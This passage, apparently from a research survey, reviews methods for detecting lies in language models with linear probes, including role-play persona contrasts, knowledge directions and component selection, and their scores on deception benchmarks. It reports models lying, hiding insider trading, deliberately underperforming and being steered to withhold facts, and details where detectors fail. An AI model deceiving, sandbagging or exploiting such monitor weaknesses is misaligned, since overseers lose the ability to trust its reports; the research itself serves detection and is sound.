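Researchers can choose the penalty, the layer and the number of components by leaving out one training task at a time, repeating the whole procedure on the others, and scoring the resulting detector on the task left out. Held-out examples from the training tasks are a poor substitute because they share those tasks' confounds.

For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues first chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out examples from the probe's own training set. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this rule picked layer 4 of an 80-layer Llama model, where the probe scored 0.645 on persona replies under their original prompts. Using a separate role-play dataset to choose the layer gave layer 22, where the probe scored 0.862. But when both replies followed the persona prompt, the probe scored 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer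 22. The role-play dataset helped with one kind of change but not the other, so the left-out tasks need to vary in more than one way.

### Setting the threshold

The safest threshold is one set using honest replies collected where the detector will run, and estimating a low false-alarm rate requires many of them. If the threshold is the highest score among 100 honest replies, the expected false-alarm rate is about 1%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 3.6%. With 1,000 honest replies and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

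*Telling FIBS* reports an encouraging result from two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. The transcripts had the same structure, with the models' reasoning removed. The most flexible probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and a threshold set on in-distribution data caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. However, the lies and the honest denials came from different models, so other differences between the models may have helped the probe.

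### Choosing a few components

A probe can also be confined to a small part of the activation space. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on a role-play dataset, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the probes on three other kinds of deception: hiding insider trading in a report, denying it when asked directly, and deliberately underperforming. The role-play probe scored 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, respectively.

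They next found the principal components of the role-play data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on each target using only the first 100 components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So those components contained the information, but the role-play probe combined them badly.

To see how well a probe trained on role-play data could do, the researchers added components one at a time. At each step they retrained the probe and kept the component that most improved its score on labeled target examples. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the resulting probes scored nearly as well as those trained on target data.

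| Target | Role-play probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels | Probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The scores in the fourth column are an upper bound, as Yoo and Skapars say, because the search used the target's labels. The researchers scored each choice of components on target examples that the search had not used, but nobody could run the search on an unlabeled task. There are about $2.5\times10^{17}$ ways to choose 15 components out of 100, and the search relied on the labels to find a good one.

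The chosen components also differ between targets. When the researchers ran the search on each full target dataset, no component appeared in all three selections, and the two insider trading tasks had none in common. Five components appeared in two selections, compared with about four expected by chance for selections of the same sizes. This doesn't prove that the targets need different directions, because different sets of components may work equally well. But the search found a usable subspace for each target, which is a much weaker result than finding one subspace for deception in general.

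Ranking components by their weight in a probe trained on the target task didn't recover the good subsets. On deliberate underperformance, a role-play probe using the top-ranked components did worse than chance. This may be because the ranking used absolute weights. A component can separate lies from honest replies strongly in both tasks but in opposite directions, and a probe trained on role-play will then give it the wrong sign for the other task. Ranking by the product of the two signed weights would test this explanation.

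Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data. They gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting other deception. The model rated no component above 6 out of 10, and it rated 19 of them 6 in both runs. One of these 19 contrasted denial with specific, incriminating detail. A component that contrasted medical leave with project updates was rated 3.

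A role-play probe confined to the 19 components that the language model selected closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary role-play probe and the upper bound on insider trading reports, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. Probes confined to the 19 components with the most variance, or to the 81 that the language model had not selected, did worse on both targets. The choice of components made little difference on direct denials of insider trading, where the ordinary probe already did well. Comparing the result with many random sets of 19 components would show how much the descriptions contributed.

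These results come from one model and one training dataset of 231 replies, 59 of them honest. The researchers excluded replies whose honesty was ambiguous, which made up 38% of the role-play data and 46% of the insider trading reports. A deployed detector would have to score such replies. Yoo and Skapars also standardized the target activations with the role-play data's averages, so task offsets remained, and a threshold carried over from role-play could still be wrong.

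### Directions from role-play

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a shared direction without using labeled lies. They asked a model to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a plausible denier, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and an archivist. All the roles answered the same ten questions, most of them about what to disclose at work. The average activation over a role's answers is its *persona vector* $v_p$. The contrast between the deceptive roles $\mathcal D$ and the honest roles $\mathcal H$ is

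$$d=\frac1{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal D}v_p-\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal H}v_p.$$

The deceptive and honest roles get the same questions, so the questions' direct effects cancel. Averaging over roles reduces the effect of anything specific to one role. The remaining difference includes everything the deceptive roles share and the honest ones lack, which may be a way of speaking as well as an intention to deceive.

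The contrast can serve as a detector by itself. Alternatively, researchers can subtract the average over all roles from each persona vector, find the principal components of the results, and describe any activation by its positions along the first few, called *persona coordinates*. A probe trained on three coordinates has far less capacity to learn quirks of its training data than one trained on thousands of dimensions, but it can't use any signal outside those three.

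Mahadik and Skapars tested both methods on five deception and five sycophancy datasets, mainly with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Probes that used three persona coordinates transferred better than ordinary probes for most pairs of datasets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred poorly, and some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Several test sets were small, and with the 22 examples in the smallest, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.11.

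*The Geometry of Lies* later tested these methods on the four models of Liars' Bench, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters. On Llama-3.3-70B, at the layer the benchmark uses, the original role-play contrast usually ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.148. The researchers therefore added four roles that deny knowledge they have, three that honestly say they don't know and three that say what they know, for a total of 12 deceptive roles and 13 honest ones. The table compares the extended contrast's average AUROC at each model's middle layer with that of probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

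| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on one dataset | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Extended role-play contrast | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Share of lies caught by the contrast at 1% false alarms | 47% | 2% | 14% | 43% |

The role-play contrast did better than single-dataset probes on three of the four models. On Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets together was a harder baseline. With denials of hazardous knowledge excluded, this pooled probe averaged 0.915 and the contrast 0.917. Role-play therefore did about as well as training on several kinds of labeled lies, without needing any.

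The original persona coordinates did worse at this scale. A probe on the first three averaged 0.639 on Llama, below the 0.732 of ordinary probes. Adding the extra roles raised the average to 0.866, still below that of the contrast alone.

Two controls help show what the contrast detects. In the first, the researchers drew 35 unrelated roles at random and formed contrasts of the same sizes from them. Of these random contrasts, 97.5% averaged less than 0.828, so the choice of deceptive and honest roles mattered. But random additions often produced a gain at least as large as adding the ten new roles did. In the second control, a contrast between sycophantic and critical roles, with no deceptive role, averaged 0.936 when the denials of knowledge were left out, the highest score of any detector in the comparison. The signal shared across the remaining datasets may be closer to accommodating someone,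 or to a manner of speaking, than to lying.

A steering experiment also suggests that the extended contrast captures manner. The researchers added the contrast to Llama's activations in 27 scenarios that gave the model a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Llama then disclosed the fact 20% of the time, down from 48%, and its answers took on the style of the deceptive roles. The original contrast had the same effect, while two random directions had almost none. An AI assistant judged all the answers for disclosure without knowing which direction had been added.

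The failure on Qwen remains unexplained. At first the model played its roles convincingly in only 28% of its answers, compared with 68% to 96% for the other models. Better prompts raised this to 69%, but the contrast still averaged only 0.469.

The contrast's score also depended on the layer. On Gemma, it averaged 0.921 at the middle layer and 0.425 three layers earlier. On Qwen, it stayed near chance until about 70% of the way through the model, then reached 0.852 at one layer. The researchers had chosen the middle layer before seeing the scores. But someone using the contrast on a new model would need labeled lies from several tasks to find a good layer, even though building the contrast requires none.

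Asking the roles more varied questions did not help. The original 30 questions plus 30 similar ones gave an average of 0.904 on Llama, and replacing the similar ones with varied ones typically gave 0.890. Pooling all 150 questions gave 0.881, below the 0.911 from the best single family of ten. Some of the new questions led honest roles to say truthfully that they didn't know, which made denials of knowledge look honest. More varied training data helps only if it preserves the difference between the two classes.

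### Lies and honest denials in the same words

On Llama, the extended contrast scored 0.912 on denials of hazardous knowledge, where the original contrast had failed. But flagging every denial scores just as well on this dataset. A contrast built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know.

The researchers therefore kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read "I do not know the answer." Because the two groups answered different questions, they could differ in topic, and some random directions would separate them by chance. The researchers scored 1,000 random directions and took the 97.5th percentile as the level to beat. For Qwen and Gemma, they built similar sets with a fixed reply or a fixed opening sentence.

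| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended role-play contrast | 0.721 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| Level to beat | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |

When the words were the same, the contrast did no better than the best random directions on Llama and Qwen, and barely better on Mistral and Gemma. The original contrast clearly beat the best random directions on Mistral, scoring 0.784, so role-play directions may carry some information beyond wording in that model.

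The *knowledge direction* in the table is meant to detect whether the model knows the answer. The researchers used 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after both sets, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. The denials were identical, so the wording of the reply could not affect the difference. The method also didn't need the model to write any lies.

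The direction did better than the random ones on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. Gemma had only 34 lies, too few for a conclusion. This is good evidence of a signal beyond the words of the reply, but that signal need not be knowledge. A classifier given only the questions could tell known from unknowable ones 95% of the time. With new questions matched in pairs, it was still right 86% of the time, and the direction built from those questions had a cosine of 0.99 with the original.

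The direction was also built from examples in the benchmark's question format. A version built without that format did about as well on identically worded replies, scoring 0.794 on Llama and 0.837 on Mistral. But on Mistral the average across datasets fell from 0.799 to 0.614, so much of the original direction's apparent transfer there depended on the format.

Versions of Llama and Mistral were also fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, a setting where lies and honest replies are both denials. On Llama, a knowledge direction built inside the fine-tuned model scored 0.861, slightly above the random level of 0.824. When the same transcripts were run through the original model, its own knowledge direction scored 0.629, which suggests most of the signal came from the fine-tuned model's state rather than the text. On Mistral, the fine-tuned model's direction scored 0.440.

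Knowledge alone does not make a reply a lie, because a model that says "Yes, I know" may be telling the truth. The researchers therefore added the knowledge score to the role-play contrast, which largely tracks denial. If each part contributes $+1$ or $-1$, the sum is $+2$ for a false denial, 0 for either kind of honest reply, and $-2$ for a false claim to know. The combined detector would catch false denials but rank false claims to know as the most honest replies. A dataset of mostly false denials would not reveal this weakness.

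On Llama's identically worded replies, the combination scored 0.787, compared with 0.721 for the contrast alone. Its average across datasets was 0.922, not clearly better than the contrast's 0.916. The combination also helped on Mistral. On Gemma, where the knowledge direction was weak, it lowered the average from 0.921 to 0.860.

### Good rankings and few lies caught

None of the six detectors in *The Geometry of Lies* caught half of the lies on any model at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest replies. The detectors' AUROCs imply rates about this low. If lies and honest replies had Gaussian scores with equal spread, the contrast's AUROCs on Llama's five datasets would imply that it catches 43% of the lies, close to the actual 47%. Under the same assumption, catching 90% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate requires a separation of about 3.6 standard deviations, or an AUROC of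 0.995.

Thresholds set on ordinary conversation also transferred poorly. A threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to everyday instructions flagged 3% of honest benchmark replies with the contrast, 7% with the combination and 23% with the knowledge direction. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions ranked Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge with an AUROC of 0.936, but caught none of the 139 lies at such a threshold.

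On a separate set of Llama's own lies, the contrast scored 0.977 and the supervised probe trained on instructions scored 0.971, a difference too small to be meaningful. The probe did better on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, most of them written by models fine-tuned to deceive. It averaged 0.784, compared with 0.705 for the contrast. The combination averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th among 30 entries. Keeping the models' written reasoning in the transcripts raised the combination to 0.758 and the contrast to 0.799.

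### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes tasks share | Labels it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | A part that survives averaging over tasks | Lies and honest replies from several tasks | High scores on training tasks, near chance on a task left out |
| Penalty on disagreement | A part that hardly changes between tasks | The same | Scores on left-out tasks fall as the penalty grows |
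| Components chosen with target labels | Directions with the same sign in both tasks | One training task and the target | The choice changes with the target |
| Components chosen by description | Contrasts that a reader can recognize as general | One training task | Random components do as well |
| Role-play contrast | A difference between deceptive and honest roles that recurs in real lies | Only the classification of roles | Honest replies that sound like a deceptive role get high scores |
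| Knowledge direction | A signal of knowing that persists during a denial | Only which questions the model can answer | Honest claims to know get high scores, or a new question format removes the signal |

The pooled probe is a good starting point for someone with labeled lies of several kinds, since it matched the role-play contrast on most of Llama's datasets and its assumption is easy to test by leaving out a task. The role-play contrast is most useful when labeled lies are scarce or all come from one source. On insider trading, the instruction-trained probe scored 0.338 on Llama and the contrast scored 0.980, but in the competition the instruction-trained probe scored higher than the contrast on six of the eight datasets. A small labeled sample from the new setting would show which of the two to use there and supply the honest replies needed to set the threshold.
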